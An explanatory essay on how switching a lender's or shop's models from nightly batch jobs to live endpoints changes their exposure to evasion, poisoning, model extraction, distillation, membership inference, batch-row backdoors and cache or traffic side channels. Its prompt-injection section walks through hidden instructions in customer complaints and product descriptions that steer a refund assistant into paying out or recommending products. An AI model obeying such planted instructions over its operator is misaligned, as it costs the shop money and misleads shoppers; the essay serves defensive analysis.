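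A contest gives a better idea of what skilled guessing can do. CUJO AI's *MLSEC 2021 Anti-phishing Evasion Track* gave participants 10 phishing pages and 7 detection models. They had to edit each page's source code so that the page looked the same in a browser but a model's estimated probability of phishing fell below 0.1. The winning team used 320 queries and the third-placed team used 608, or about 5 and 9 for each of the 70 combinations of page and model. According to Apruzzese and colleagues, both teams relied only on their knowledge of phishing. The winning team was the last to submit a solution and the third-placed team was the first, so the query count leaves out much of the effort, which was the time people spent.

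If each attempt depends on the previous answer, an expert who needs nine attempts would take nine nights against a nightly job but only an afternoon at an endpoint. The nightly job would therefore delay him by little more than a week, though it would stop an algorithm that needs thousands of steps. An attacker who doesn't use the model's answers gains nothing from the switch. *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) regards simple changes made without any queries as the most practical attacks on network intrusion detection.

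Live systems also differ in how clearly they reveal their decisions. Apruzzese and colleagues describe Facebook's spam detection as a system with several layers, the first of them meant to block large-scale attacks, including those that rely on many queries. Because the outcome combines several layers and doesn't appear instantly, a spammer may not know which change made the difference. The lender's endpoint gives an unambiguous decision in 200 milliseconds, so it is closer to the conditions in the research papers than many security products are.

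In a survey by Grosse and colleagues, about 35 per cent of respondents gave outsiders the access that black-box evasion requires, while only 4 per cent met the conditions for white-box attacks. Grosse and colleagues emphasise that 8 of 11 black-box attacks in an earlier review needed between 100 and 1,000 queries, and that only 4.8 per cent of respondents set their limit in that range. But systems with a higher limit, or none, also allow 1,000 queries. Together, those groups make up about 24 per cent of respondents, so the attacks are feasible against a substantial minority of systems, even if few criminals use them.

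Guessing and algorithmic attacks also differ less than the dispute implies. *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* (2025) considers attackers who use fuzzing, trying many random variations and keeping the best candidate each time. The Boundary Attack does much the same. A fraudster might use a short script that varies the stated income and records which applications pass. The script computes no gradients, but he benefits from a fast endpoint as much as a researcher does. He is a more likely attacker for the lender than anyone running HopSkipJump.

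### Features that change moments before a request

If the lender adds features that are only useful in real time, an applicant can influence the model without lying on the form. The table gives some examples.

| Live signal | What an applicant can do just before applying | What a job at one in the morning could see |
|---|---|---|
| Account balance | Borrow money, pay it in, apply, then pay it back | The money came and went |
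| Phone location | Make the phone report a false position | Other positions from the same phone that day |
| Number of open applications | Send several at once, before the count updates | All of the day's applications together |
| Time spent on the form | Wait before pressing the button | Nothing more than the endpoint sees |

An endpoint can still reject a record with a missing field or an age of 300, but without a staging step it can't wait and compare records. If a deposit arrives at 10:00, the loan application at 10:01, and the money leaves at 10:05, the record doesn't yet show the withdrawal when the application arrives. If ten applications for the same person arrive within a second, each feature lookup may show no other open applications, and the lender may pay out ten loans. The nightly job had all ten in the same set of records, and staff could still reject them in the morning.

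Staging doesn't catch everything. An applicant who knows that the job runs at one in the morning can leave the borrowed money in his account until two, so staging only makes the trick slower and more expensive. A live feature is also harder to manipulate if it covers a long period. A deposit of 5,000 that stays for one day raises the current balance by 5,000 but the 90-day average by only about 56.

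Almeida suggests replacing vulnerable features with older information from a trusted source. The lender would then lose some of the freshness that made it want live features. That loss may be too great for a fraud model, which has to detect that someone has used a card in two countries within an hour. Loan applications are less urgent, and yesterday's balance from the bank's own records may predict repayment almost as well as the current one.

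### Prompt injection before and after the switch

Prompt injection doesn't require numerical features and often doesn't require a search. A language model receives its operator's instructions and the material it is supposed to process as one stream of text, and it can't reliably tell them apart. Someone who writes part of the material can therefore add their own instructions, as a candidate could in the nightly résumé job. Attackers sometimes write these instructions in white text on a white page or put them in a part of the document that people rarely read.

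Suppose a shop uses a language model to read customers' complaints and propose refunds. In the nightly version, a customer emails about a broken cup and hides an instruction telling the model to recommend the maximum refund. The model may obey, but an employee sees the proposal alongside the complaint the next morning, and the customer hears back several days later. He won't know whether the instruction failed or the employee overruled the model.

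The shop then replaces the job with a live assistant that can issue refunds of up to 50 by itself. The customer now sees within seconds how the assistant responds. If it refuses, its wording may reveal something about the rules it follows, and he can rephrase his request. He could already have practised on a public chatbot, but it wouldn't have had the shop's instructions or access to its refund system. When an attempt succeeds, the assistant pays out before anyone reads the conversation. Fast answers help the customer find wording that works, but the shop loses money because the assistant is allowed to issue refunds. A live assistant that only drafted proposals for an employee would still give him fast feedback, but it couldn't pay him.

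A language model can also give different answers to the same text. If an injected instruction works 2 per cent of the time and the attempts are independent, 100 attempts have an 87 per cent chance of at least one success (1 − 0.98¹⁰⁰). The customer doesn't need to see the result of one attempt before making the next, so they could also send 100 emails to the nightly job in a single evening, although an employee is likely to notice 100 copies of the same complaint.

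The person who writes an instruction isn't always the one talking to the assistant. A seller could hide an instruction in a product description, and the assistant would read it when a shopper asked about the product. The shopper gets the quick answer, so the seller doesn't automatically benefit from the speed. But he can pose as a shopper, ask about his own product and edit the description until the assistant recommends it. If the shop generated its recommendations once a night, he would have to wait until the next day to see the effect of each edit.

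### Retraining on live data

Almeida argues that attackers will eventually find weaknesses in any model that users can influence, and that frequent retraining is the only sustainable remedy at scale. If engineers write a special rule against each trick, the rules pile up and attackers move on to new tricks. He says it is better to accept that some exploits will succeed and use them as training data, so that the next version of the model recognises them.

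Retraining also makes an attacker's knowledge of the model out of date. *Evasion Adversarial Attacks Remain Impractical Against ML-based Network Intrusion Detection Systems* (2023) argues that evasion is especially impractical against models that keep changing, and criticises earlier reviews for leaving such models out. Retraining helps less when the attacker can search quickly. If he needs 1,000 successive answers from a nightly job, weekly retraining would replace the model about 140 times before he finished. At an endpoint without query limits, he could repeat the whole search in 200 seconds after each retraining.

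Retraining a model on data from a live system is risky because some of the data come from attackers. A fraudster could apply for a hundred small loans, all naming the same little-known employer, and repay them promptly. The next version of the model may learn that people who work there are safe borrowers. He could then apply for large loans naming the same employer, and disappear. A hundred records are only 0.3 per cent of the 35,000 applications that the lender receives in a week. But if 20 genuine applicants name that employer in the same week, the planted records make up 83 per cent of that week's data about the employer. The fraudster would have to pay interest and obtain a hundred identities, so the attack would be profitable only if the later loans were large.

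Much of the research on poisoning assumes a cruder attacker. Grosse and colleagues note that 13 of 16 poisoning papers in an earlier survey altered between 10 and 30 per cent of the training data, but few of their own respondents' systems would have exposed that much. About 72 per cent of respondents said that outsiders had no access to their training data. That figure may understate the exposure of systems that retrain on what users submit. A lender could truthfully say that outsiders have no access to its training database, even though applicants supply 8 of the 20 values in every record.

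Speed causes a subtler problem because the lender doesn't know straight away which decisions were wrong. A cardholder may take 30 days to notice and dispute a fraudulent payment. If a fraud model retrains every night and counts undisputed payments as legitimate, yesterday's successful fraud goes into the training data as an example of normal behaviour. Retraining then reinforces the weakness it was supposed to correct, even if the attacker didn't plan to poison the data.

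Waiting for reliable labels solves most of this but delays learning about new fraud. If the fraud team uses only payments that are at least 30 days old, a model that retrains monthly may take up to 60 days to learn about a new trick, while one that retrains nightly still takes only about 31. Investigators can shorten the delay by confirming individual fraud cases by hand and adding them to the training data early. This is safer than adding every recent payment and assuming that those nobody has disputed are legitimate.

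Switching from nightly to live scoring makes poisoning easier, but it doesn't create the risk by itself, because the lender can retrain at any of these speeds either way. After each retraining, the fraudster can enter the little-known employer's name in a quote tool and see at once whether the quote has improved. As soon as it has, he can stop paying for small loans.

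## Copying the model and learning about its training data

A fraudster who copied the lender's model could test lies on the copy instead of on the quote tool. Tramèr, Zhang and colleagues (2016), in *Stealing Machine Learning Models via Prediction APIs*, list this as one of three reasons to copy a model, along with avoiding the owner's charge for each query and learning about the people in the training data. Some models can be copied with so few queries that the speed of the answers hardly matters.

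### Solving for the weights of a loan model

Suppose the lender's model is a logistic regression, a standard way of estimating the probability of a yes-or-no outcome. It multiplies each of the 20 features by a fixed weight, adds the results and a constant called the intercept, and converts the total into a probability of default:

p = 1 / (1 + e^−(w₁x₁ + … + w₂₀x₂₀ + b))

Here the x's are the features, the w's are the weights and b is the intercept. Anyone who sees the exact p can reverse the conversion:

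ln(p / (1 − p)) = w₁x₁ + … + w₂₀x₂₀ + b

The attacker can calculate the left side from the answer, and he knows the x's because he chose them. So each query gives him one linear equation in 21 unknowns, the 20 weights and the intercept. With 21 queries he can solve for all of them, as long as the equations are linearly independent, meaning that none can be derived from the others.

Suppose the score rises from 0.10 to 0.16 when the attacker adds one missed payment and changes nothing else. The left side goes from −2.197 to −1.658, so the weight for missed payments is 0.539.

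The attacker can write all 21 queries before seeing any answers, so a single batch request is enough, as Tramèr and colleagues point out. If the lender let a business partner add a file to the nightly job and sent back the scores, the partner could recover the whole model by morning from 21 rows. A real-time endpoint would cut the time to about four seconds, but the partner would get the same copy. For this attack, the switch to an endpoint matters only if people who used to see just a decision can now see scores, or if new callers gain access.

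An ordinary applicant has a harder task because he supplies only 8 of the features. The other 12 stay the same each time he applies, so they combine with the intercept into one constant, leaving 9 unknowns. If the endpoint returns scores, he can find the 8 weights and his constant with nine queries, then calculate his score for any set of false answers without contacting the lender again. To find the other 12 weights and the intercept, he would need one query for each of 12 more identities with different credit records that he knows in full. The total is again 21 queries, but they require 13 identities.

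### Extraction from commercial services in 2016

Tramèr and colleagues tried such attacks on Amazon and BigML, two companies that let customers train models and query them over the internet. Instead of a real victim's models, they attacked models they had trained in their own accounts. The copies in the table matched the originals on every input the researchers tested.

| Service | Model | Dataset | Queries | Time |
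|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | Logistic regression | Handwritten digits | 650 | 70 seconds |
| Amazon | Logistic regression | Adult (predicting income) | 1,485 | 149 seconds |
| BigML | Decision tree | German Credit | 1,150 | 631 seconds |
| BigML | Decision tree | Steak Survey | 4,013 | 2,088 seconds |

These figures are ten years old and come from services that returned very precise confidence values, so they don't show what an attack on either company would take today, but the arithmetic behind them still holds. The digits model has 64 features and chooses among 10 digits, so it has 10 × 65 = 650 unknowns, which matches the number of queries. The income model took more queries because Amazon sorted numerical features into ranges before scoring, and the attackers had to find where each range began by trial and error.

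Tramèr and colleagues used Amazon's real-time interface even for the digits model, whose queries they could have sent in one file, because the batch service took a long time to process each job. But they expected batch predictions to be faster for attacks that need many independent queries.

Equation solving doesn't work on decision trees, because their scores change only when a feature crosses a split. Every path through the splits ends in a leaf, and all records in the same leaf get the same score. The attacker uses the score to identify the leaf. He submits a record, then changes one feature at a time until the score changes. If it changes when stated income passes 30,000, the tree has a split there. He locates each split by repeatedly halving the range it could be in, then does the same from every new leaf he finds.

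BigML also accepted records with missing values and returned the score for the last node the tree could reach. This cut the queries needed to copy the German Credit tree from 1,722 to 1,150, and those for a tree that rated the importance of emails from 12,888 to 4,081. The lender's model server rejects records with missing fields, so an attacker there would need the slower method. An applicant would also see only the branches his own credit record leads to.

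Returning only labels slows copying but doesn't prevent it. For binary logistic regressions, Tramèr and colleagues needed 41 queries on average when they could see probabilities. With only labels, an older method that searches for the decision boundary along each feature took about 2,050. A more efficient method was to query some random inputs, train a copy on the answers, and then query the inputs that the copy classified with the least confidence. After several rounds and an average of 827 queries, the copy's output matched the original's on more than 99 per cent of inputs. They didn't test label-only attacks on decision trees.

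### Part of a production language model

A modern language model has far too many parameters to solve for all of them in this way. Carlini, Paleka and colleagues (2024), in *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model*, recovered one layer of such models through OpenAI's public interface. OpenAI gave permission for the attack and confirmed the results.

A language model's last layer multiplies an internal list of numbers by a large matrix to score every token (a word or part of a word) in its vocabulary, and the model uses these scores to pick the next token. In one version of Meta's LLaMA, the internal list has 4,096 numbers and the vocabulary has 32,000 tokens. Since all 32,000 scores come from only 4,096 numbers, an attacker who collects the scores for slightly more than 4,096 prompts finds that every further set is a combination of earlier ones. The number of sets collected before this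 happens reveals the length of the internal list, known as the model's width. The same data also reveal the matrix, except that the attacker can't tell which coordinate system the model uses internally.

OpenAI's interface gave the log probabilities of only the five most likely tokens, but it let callers add a bias to the scores of tokens they chose. To recover the other scores, Carlini and colleagues used a large bias to push four unlikely tokens at a time into the top five, compared them with a fifth token as a reference, and subtracted the bias.

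The researchers recovered the whole matrix for two older OpenAI models, ada for $4 and babbage for $12, and found widths of 1,024 and 2,048. They also found the widths of two versions of GPT-3.5 Turbo, for about $200 and $800, and agreed not to publish them. They didn't extract those two models' matrices, but estimated that doing so would cost $2,000 and $8,000.

In response, OpenAI and Google changed their interfaces to block the attack or make it more expensive. Carlini and colleagues suggest removing the bias option, or not letting callers combine it with log probabilities. Hiding the log probabilities alone isn't enough, because an attacker can adjust the biases until a different token ranks first. Their best attack without log probabilities needed 3.7 queries for each token's score, compared with 0.25 for the main attack.

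The attack depended on two options in the interface, and a batch service with the same options would have been just as vulnerable. Moving to a real-time endpoint can still introduce the weakness, because a nightly job that summarises documents may return only text, while the software behind the new endpoint may also let callers see log probabilities and set biases. The practical damage seems small, as Carlini and colleagues see no immediate consequences of losing this one layer and no obvious way to extend the attack to the rest of the model.

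### The copying campaigns of 2026

A competitor rarely needs a model's exact parameters, because they can train their own model on a large number of the original's answers, a technique called distillation. AI companies routinely distil their own large models into smaller, cheaper ones, but several forbid outsiders from distilling their models.

Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (February 2026) describes a campaign of more than 100,000 prompts against Google's Gemini models. The attackers tried to make Gemini reveal its full reasoning, which it normally only summarises, apparently to reproduce its reasoning ability in languages other than English. Google says it recognised the attack as it happened and protected the reasoning.

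Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), published the same month, reports much larger numbers. Anthropic accuses three Chinese companies of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models. It attributes over 13 million of these to MiniMax, over 3.4 million to Moonshot AI and over 150,000 to DeepSeek.

In September, Anthropic claimed it had found a campaign roughly nine times as large as those three together. The Straits Times' *Anthropic disrupts Russian, Chinese AI campaigns targeting its Claude models* (2026) reports that Anthropic attributed the campaign to Alibaba and counted more than 151 million exchanges between May and July, with a peak of nearly 3 million a day from more than 3,500 accounts. According to Exame's *Anthropic acusa modelos chineses de usar o Claude sem autorização* (2026), the accounts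 all used one fixed prompt meant to draw out the model's reasoning. Anthropic also attributed more than 12 million exchanges over 14 days in July to DeepSeek.

The companies themselves count the traffic, decide which of it is illicit and name competitors as the culprits. Ars Technica's *Attackers prompted Gemini over 100,000 times while trying to clone it* (2026) calls Google's report a self-assessment that presents the company as both victim and hero. Anthropic also has a political interest, since it supports limits on chip exports to China and presents the campaigns as a reason for them. In September, NSA, CISA and FBI's *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026) accused six Chinese firms, including all four that Anthropic had named in these cases. This makes it more likely that large-scale copying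 took place, but the US government isn't neutral either, and its support for the general accusation doesn't confirm Anthropic's counts.

If those counts are roughly right, per-account limits would have been only a modest obstacle. The Alibaba campaign averaged about 470 exchanges a day per account. With a limit of 100 a day, the operators would have needed about 16,400 accounts, and Anthropic says one reseller network managed more than 20,000 at once.

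Most of this copying needs volume rather than quick answers. An operator who sends one fixed prompt with millions of different questions could submit them all in overnight batches. According to Anthropic, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to a new Anthropic model within 24 hours of its release. Even that, MiniMax's most adaptive move, would have been possible with nightly batches.

Two other methods in Anthropic's accounts do benefit from a live service. DeepSeek allegedly had Claude grade answers for reinforcement learning, in which a model produces answers, receives grades and adjusts before trying again. If the grading ran overnight, each round would take a day. Moonshot and DeepSeek also allegedly passed their own customers' live conversations to Claude and used its replies as training data. Exame reports that Moonshot showed the replies to those customers as if they came from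 its own model, Kimi, so Claude would have had to answer while the customers waited.

The lender is unlikely to face an attack on this scale, but its model is also much easier to copy. Google Threat Intelligence Group also warns owners of custom models, and gives the example of a competitor copying a model tuned for financial analysis. A rival with a few thousand scored applications could probably learn a good deal about how the lender sets its prices and whom it rejects.

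### Services that choose among several models

In all the attacks so far, the attacker assumes that the same model answers every query. That was true of the nightly job, which had hours to run the lender's best model on every record. A live service has a latency budget, so its owner may keep several models and use a smaller, less accurate one when time is short.

This can spoil a simple extraction attack. If two logistic regressions answer 21 queries between them, the attacker's equations usually have a solution that matches neither model. He may not notice until he makes a 22nd query and finds that his copy predicts the wrong score.

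*Pareto-Secure Machine Learning (PSML)* (Sanyal, Hung and colleagues, 2023) studies a service that lets each caller set a minimum accuracy and a maximum delay, and picks a model that meets both. The caller never learns which model answered. The paper develops a method, called fingerprinting, for finding the requirements that make the service consistently choose a particular model. The service returns an error when no model meets both requirements, so an attacker could fix the maximum delay at 100 milliseconds and raise the minimum accuracy until the error appears. Just below that point, only the most accurate model within the time limit qualifies.

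Copies made with fingerprinting and 4,000 queries came within 1 per cent of copies made by attacking a single known model, in both accuracy and agreement with the original. Without fingerprinting, accuracy was up to 14.6 per cent lower. Adding random noise to the callers' stated demands reduced the attack's accuracy by up to 9.8 per cent. The noise also made the service fail to meet honest callers' demands more often, although it still met them for over 80 per cent of queries.

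Choosing among models thus gives some protection if callers can't influence the choice. If the lender's endpoint switched models only when it was busy, an attacker could try to reach the large model by sending queries at four in the morning, when that model was probably free.

### Membership inference

The fact that someone's record was in a model's training data can itself be sensitive. If the lender trained its model on past borrowers, being in the data shows that a person once borrowed there. If a clinic trained a model only on patients with a certain illness, being in the data reveals a person's diagnosis.

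Membership inference is possible because models often predict more accurately on records they were trained on. Suppose a man defaulted on a loan in 2023. A model trained on his record might put his probability of default at 0.97, while a model trained only on other people's records might put it at 0.80. An attacker who has the man's record and knows that he defaulted submits it and looks at the score. To check whether 0.97 is suspiciously high, the attacker can train other models on similar data without the man's record and compare their scores. If they all give about 0.80, the man was probably in the lender's training data. If they also give 0.97, the score is high because he was an obvious risk.

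The label-only variant uses stability instead of confidence. A record the model has learned well tends to lie further from the boundary where the model's decision changes. The attacker makes 100 slightly altered copies of the record and counts how many get the same decision as the original. If 98 do, but only 80 would with his own models, the record is more likely to have been in the training data. This takes about 100 times as many queries but no more rounds, because he can prepare all the copies in advance. He could instead search for the nearest point at which the decision changes, as in an evasion attack, but then each query would depend on the one before.

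The attack fails when a model behaves the same way on records it was trained on and records it wasn't. A logistic regression with 21 parameters, trained on 50,000 loans, can store little about any one borrower, so removing his record would hardly change his score. A large neural network trained many times over on the same few thousand records is much more exposed.

Even when there is a difference, the attacker may be unable to draw reliable conclusions from it. Suppose he tests a million people, of whom 50,000 were in the training data. If his test flags 60 per cent of members and 20 per cent of everyone else, it flags 30,000 members and 190,000 non-members, so only about 14 per cent of the people flagged were borrowers. A stricter test might flag 2 per cent of members and 0.01 per cent of non-members, or 1,000 and 95 people. It would miss almost every member, but about 91 per cent of the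 people it flagged would be borrowers. An attack with a low average success rate can therefore still pose a serious risk to a few people, typically those with unusual records.

Some membership inference attacks appear to succeed without detecting anything the model has memorised. If all the members in a test borrowed before 2024 and all the non-members applied later, a method that only recognises older loans will appear to detect membership. A fair test compares members and non-members who were equally likely to have been in the training data.

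At the lender's own endpoint, the attacker also has to get someone else's record into the model. He can type in that person's 8 answers, but the lender adds the other 12 values itself, so he must apply in that person's name. A business partner who can submit all 20 features doesn't need to do this, whether the partner calls an endpoint or sends a nightly file.

Copying a model can also expose training data directly. Tramèr and colleagues attacked a kernel logistic regression, a less common type of model whose formula contains some of the training records. They solved for its parameters and recovered recognisable versions of handwritten digits from its training data. None of the commercial services they examined offered this type of model at the time.

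### Which attacks need quick answers

The table gives estimates of how long some of these attacks would take if a nightly job accepted the attacker's files and returned the same kind of output as the endpoint.

| Attack | Queries | Does each query depend on earlier answers? | Time with a nightly job |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression, exact scores | 21 for the lender's model | No | One night |
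| Decision tree, scores | 1,150 for German Credit | Yes, but many searches can run side by side | About four months |
| Logistic regression, label-only | 827 on average | Only from one round to the next | One night per round |
| Last layer of a language model | Under 20 million for ada | Hardly | A few nights, if the job accepts that many |
| Distillation with a fixed prompt | 100,000 to 151 million | No | As long as the volume takes |
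| Membership inference, scores | 1 per record | No | One night |
| Membership inference, label-only | About 100 per record | No, with altered copies | One night |

The figure for the decision tree assumes that the attacker explores all the branches at one level together. At each level, finding the feature the tree splits on takes one night, and finding the split value by repeatedly halving the range takes about ten, so a tree 11 levels deep takes about 120 nights. Sending the 1,150 queries one a night would take more than three years, while sending them to the lender's real-time endpoint takes less than four minutes. The switch therefore helps someone copying a tree far more than someone copying a logistic regression.

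Extraction can also let other attacks work without quick answers. Tramèr and colleagues showed this with a face recognition model trained on pictures of 40 people. An earlier attack had used about 20,600 queries to reconstruct each recognisable face, repeatedly adjusting an image to raise the model's confidence in one person's name. If each query had to wait for a nightly job, a single face would take 56 years. Tramèr and colleagues instead sent 41,216 queries that didn't depend on one another, built a copy of the model from the answers, and used it to reconstruct all 40 faces on their own computer. A nightly job that accepted a file of that size would have returned all the answers by the next morning.

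## Leaks, overload and cost when many callers share one service

Model extraction and membership inference get information out of the model. On a shared live service, a caller may also find out what other callers are sending, or slow them down. The nightly job mostly ruled out these risks because it processed one owner's records and no applicant was waiting for a result.

### Leaks between requests in the same batch

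With dynamic batching, a live model server stacks requests that arrive close together into a table with one row per request, runs the model on the whole table, and returns each row's result to the right caller. In a properly built model, each result depends only on its own row, but the hardware doesn't guarantee this.

Küchler, Petrov and colleagues (2025), in *Architectural Backdoors for Within-Batch Data Stealing and Model Inference Manipulation*, built models that mix the rows on purpose. They added a few operations to the model's graph, which specifies its computations and their order. These operations do nothing until a request contains a secret trigger, such as a particular command at the start of a prompt. They then copy data from one row to another. One version gives the attacker the answer meant for another caller, while a second version gives the other caller the attacker's answer.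 Both work every time the trigger fires.

A third version shifts the model's internal values for someone else's request, which can make the model repeat that person's question in its answer or refuse to help. This method is less certain. On three small language models, changing the values in the most effective place made the models repeat the question in 88 to 100 per cent of trials, compared with 5 to 8 per cent without the change.

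These attacks require someone to alter the model before its owner deploys it, so a caller can't mount them with a credential alone. Küchler and colleagues consider the main risk to be third parties who convert popular models to other formats or publish adapted versions on public sites. The attacker also can't choose whose request is processed alongside his, so he can eavesdrop on random callers but will have trouble targeting a particular one.

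Although the paper concentrates on language models, the same method works on other kinds. If the lender's model contained such a backdoor, an applicant could take over the good score of another applicant in the same batch and get a loan. The lender's nightly job is in one way more exposed to this attack than its endpoint, because the job always runs his record alongside others. The endpoint receives an application every 17 seconds on average, so if the server holds requests for 10 milliseconds, only about one in 1,700 will share a batch with another. An attacker could still keep trying, and the endpoint would pay him without review. On a busy public service, he would share nearly every batch with someone.

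As a defence, Küchler and colleagues propose the Batch Isolation Checker, a program that examines a model's graph before deployment. It gives each row a label, follows the labels through every operation, and checks that each result carries only its own row's label. They ran it on 1,680 model files from a public collection. It proved 361 of them free of leaks between rows and found leaks in 269. The other 1,050 got neither verdict, partly because the checker needs the sizes of all the data in advance and a rule for every operation. A proof covers only the input sizes checked, so an owner has to repeat the check for each size used in production.

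The 269 leaks were accidental and came from dynamic quantisation, which saves computation by rounding each number to one of 256 levels between the lowest and highest values present. The software took those two values from the whole batch, so one caller's numbers affected how it rounded everyone else's. In a simplified example where a model rounds incomes this way, a batch with incomes from 0 to 100,000 has levels about 392 apart. If someone in the batch claims an income of 10 million, the levels are about 39,200 apart, and incomes of 24,000 and 40,000 round to the same level. Küchler and colleagues think this leak may be hard to exploit, but it allows a stranger's input to change an honest applicant's score.

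### Response times and cached prompts

A language model has to process the whole prompt before it begins its answer. For each token, it computes intermediate values, which the server keeps in the key-value cache. In nearly all chat models, a token's values depend only on that token and the ones before it. If two prompts start with the same 2,000 tokens, the server can compute the values for that shared prefix once and reuse them, so the second answer starts sooner.

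Suppose an attacker suspects that a company is asking a model about a certain contract, and he knows how the contract begins. He can test his guess by sending the model that opening. If the answer starts unusually quickly, somebody probably sent the same text recently.

Gu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Prompt Caching in Language Model APIs*, tested 17 providers for prompt caching in September and October 2024. In the strictest version of the test, one account sent a prompt of 5,000 random letters, and an account in a different organisation then sent a prompt that shared the first 95 per cent. The researchers compared 250 response times obtained this way with 250 for new prompts. They counted a difference as evidence of caching only if chance would produce one that large less than about once in 100 million tests. Each test cost at most $8.44.

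| Result in late 2024 | Providers |
|---|---|
| Cache shared among all customers | Azure, Deep Infra, Fireworks, Lepton, OpenAI, Perplexity, Replicate |
| Cache shared only within a customer's organisation | Anthropic |
| No caching detected from response times | Amazon, Cohere, DeepSeek, Google, Groq, Hyperbolic, Mistral, OctoAI, Together |

At OpenAI and Azure, the cache shared among all customers was for an embedding model, which turns text into numbers for uses such as search. OpenAI's chat model shared its cache only within an organisation, as the company's documentation said. DeepSeek did cache prompts, separately for each user, but this made no measurable difference to response time. The researchers reported their results to the providers in October 2024, and at least five made changes, such as ending cache sharing between organisations. OpenAI fixed its embedding model before the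 paper came out. The table therefore doesn't describe what these companies do today.

Reconstructing an unknown prompt is much harder than confirming a guess. An attacker could try every possible next token and keep the one that gets the fastest answer, but a single mistake makes the later guesses useless. The attacker can't simply repeat a measurement either, because the first attempt puts the guess in the cache. Gu and colleagues couldn't carry out a practical attack of this kind. *Governing the KV Cache* (2026) seems to contradict them, as it lists three attacks that exploit cache timing and reports success rates of up to 100 per cent on unprotected servers. On its test server, a cached prompt took 22 per cent as long to produce a first token as a new one.

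Differences in test conditions may explain much of the disagreement. Abu Bakar (2026), in *Characterizing Contention-Induced Reliability Collapse in KV-Cache Timing Side Channels*, measured the signal on a live server while adding artificial traffic. With only the server's usual traffic, the cached prompt was faster than the uncached one in 79 per cent of pairs. This fell to 63 per cent when two programs also sent constant requests, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. Even then, an attacker who took the majority result of nine independent measurements would be right about 80 per cent of the time, but independent measurements are difficult to get because his own guesses enter the cache. The finding comes from one author and mainly one server. Abu Bakar explicitly doesn't recommend heavy traffic as a defence, and an attacker could wait until traffic was light.

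The simplest remedy is to give every user a separate cache. Gu and colleagues expect this to keep much of the benefit of caching, because different users rarely send prompts with the same long beginning. *Mirage* (2026) counts the loss of shared beginnings as a drawback. How much is lost depends on the service. In the shop's refund assistant, every conversation starts with the same instructions, so with separate caches the server would have to process them again for each customer. *Governing the KV Cache* proposes sharing the common beginning and separating users' entries only from the point where their prompts differ. In its simulations, this kept about 93 per cent of the benefit.

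The shop's nightly complaints job could also reuse cached instructions, but customers heard back days later and couldn't have noticed a saving of half a second. The prefix leak applies only to language models and related text models, but the lender could create a similar leak if its feature lookup kept recently fetched credit files in memory. An application in someone's name would then get a faster answer if that person had applied within the past hour.

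### What encrypted traffic reveals

An eavesdropper may be able to learn something about an answer without using the service. Web traffic normally travels under Transport Layer Security (TLS), which encrypts the content of messages but doesn't hide their size or timing. Many chat services stream their answers, sending each word or group of words as soon as it is ready. Someone on the same Wi-Fi network or at the user's internet provider can therefore see a sequence of packets whose sizes reflect the lengths of the words, even though they can't read the answer.

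McDonald and Bar Or (2025), in *Whisper Leak*, tested whether this sequence gives away the topic of a conversation. They wrote 100 versions of a question about the legality of money laundering and sent each version 100 times to 28 language models. They also sent 11,716 unrelated questions. They then trained programs to recognise the topic from packet sizes and timing alone. For 17 of the models, the best program scored above 98 per cent on a measure that combines how many target conversations a program finds with how often its alarms are right.

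The paper also estimates what would happen if only one conversation in 10,000 concerned the topic. For 17 models, it projects that an eavesdropper could find 20 per cent of the target conversations without any false alarms. But for 9 of those 17, finding half of the target conversations would reduce the share of correct alarms to 10.5 per cent or less. A single false alarm among about 2,340 unrelated conversations, a fifth of the unrelated questions in the study, would produce the 10.5 per cent figure. The projections of no false alarms therefore probably mean that none occurred in a sample of that size. A program that wrongly flags one conversation in 2,000 would have about a 30 per cent chance of raising no false alarms in such a sample, but among 10,000 conversations it would raise five for the one target conversation. McDonald and Bar Or warn that the projections go well beyond their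 data. But the attack improved as they collected more examples, and an eavesdropper could watch the same person for weeks.

They tried three defences and compared them on one of OpenAI's models, which they chose because it resisted the defences. With the model hosted by Microsoft, adding random text to each packet lowered the attack's score from 97.5 to 92.9 per cent. With the same model hosted by OpenAI, sending five tokens at a time lowered the score from 98.2 to 94.8 per cent, and adding fake packets lowered it from 98.1 to 93.3 per cent. Adding fake packets also typically doubled or tripled the traffic. Sending tokens in groups worked much better on most of the other models they tried.

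OpenAI and xAI deployed fixes in August 2025, Mistral in September and Microsoft in October. Other providers declined or didn't reply. Microsoft's public account of the research, *Whisper Leak* (2025), says the company's own fix reduces the attack to a level it no longer considers a practical risk. It also suggests that worried users choose answers that arrive all at once. This removes the packet sequence, but the total size and time still roughly indicate the answer's length.

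Other techniques that speed up language models leak information in similar ways. In speculative decoding, a fast method drafts several tokens and the main model checks them together. The main model accepts more drafted tokens at once when the text is predictable, so the traffic pattern depends on what the model is writing. One study in Schneier's round-up, *Side-Channel Attacks Against LLMs*, used these patterns to identify which of 50 prompts a user had sent. Accuracy was above 75 per cent for all four speculative methods when the models' answers varied little, but only 24 per cent for one of them when the answers varied more. Guessing would have been right 2 per cent of the time.

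The experiments on streaming and speculative decoding cover only language models. The lender sends a short decision in one piece, so there is no sequence to analyse. But if its approval message is 900 characters long and its refusal 400, an eavesdropper on the applicant's network can tell them apart by length. The lender can prevent this by making both messages the same length. The nightly job wrote the model's results to a database inside the lender's own network, although an email sent the next day could also reveal the decision by its length.

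### Waiting times near capacity

Callers of a live service also compete for its time. A simple formula from queueing theory shows how this affects them:

T = 1 / (μ − λ)

Here T is the average time from a request's arrival to its answer, μ is the number of requests the server can finish per second, and λ is the number that arrive per second. The formula assumes a single queue, arrivals at random moments, and processing times that vary randomly around their average. Real servers differ, but most show the same sharp rise in waiting time near full capacity.

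Suppose an endpoint can finish 10 requests a second. With 5 arrivals a second, the average response time is 1/5 of a second. If an attacker sends another 4 a second, the average rises to one second. Everyone then waits five times as long, even though the attacker sends less traffic than the honest callers and the endpoint still has spare capacity. At 9.9 arrivals a second, the average is 10 seconds, and at 10 or more the queue grows for as long as the traffic lasts.

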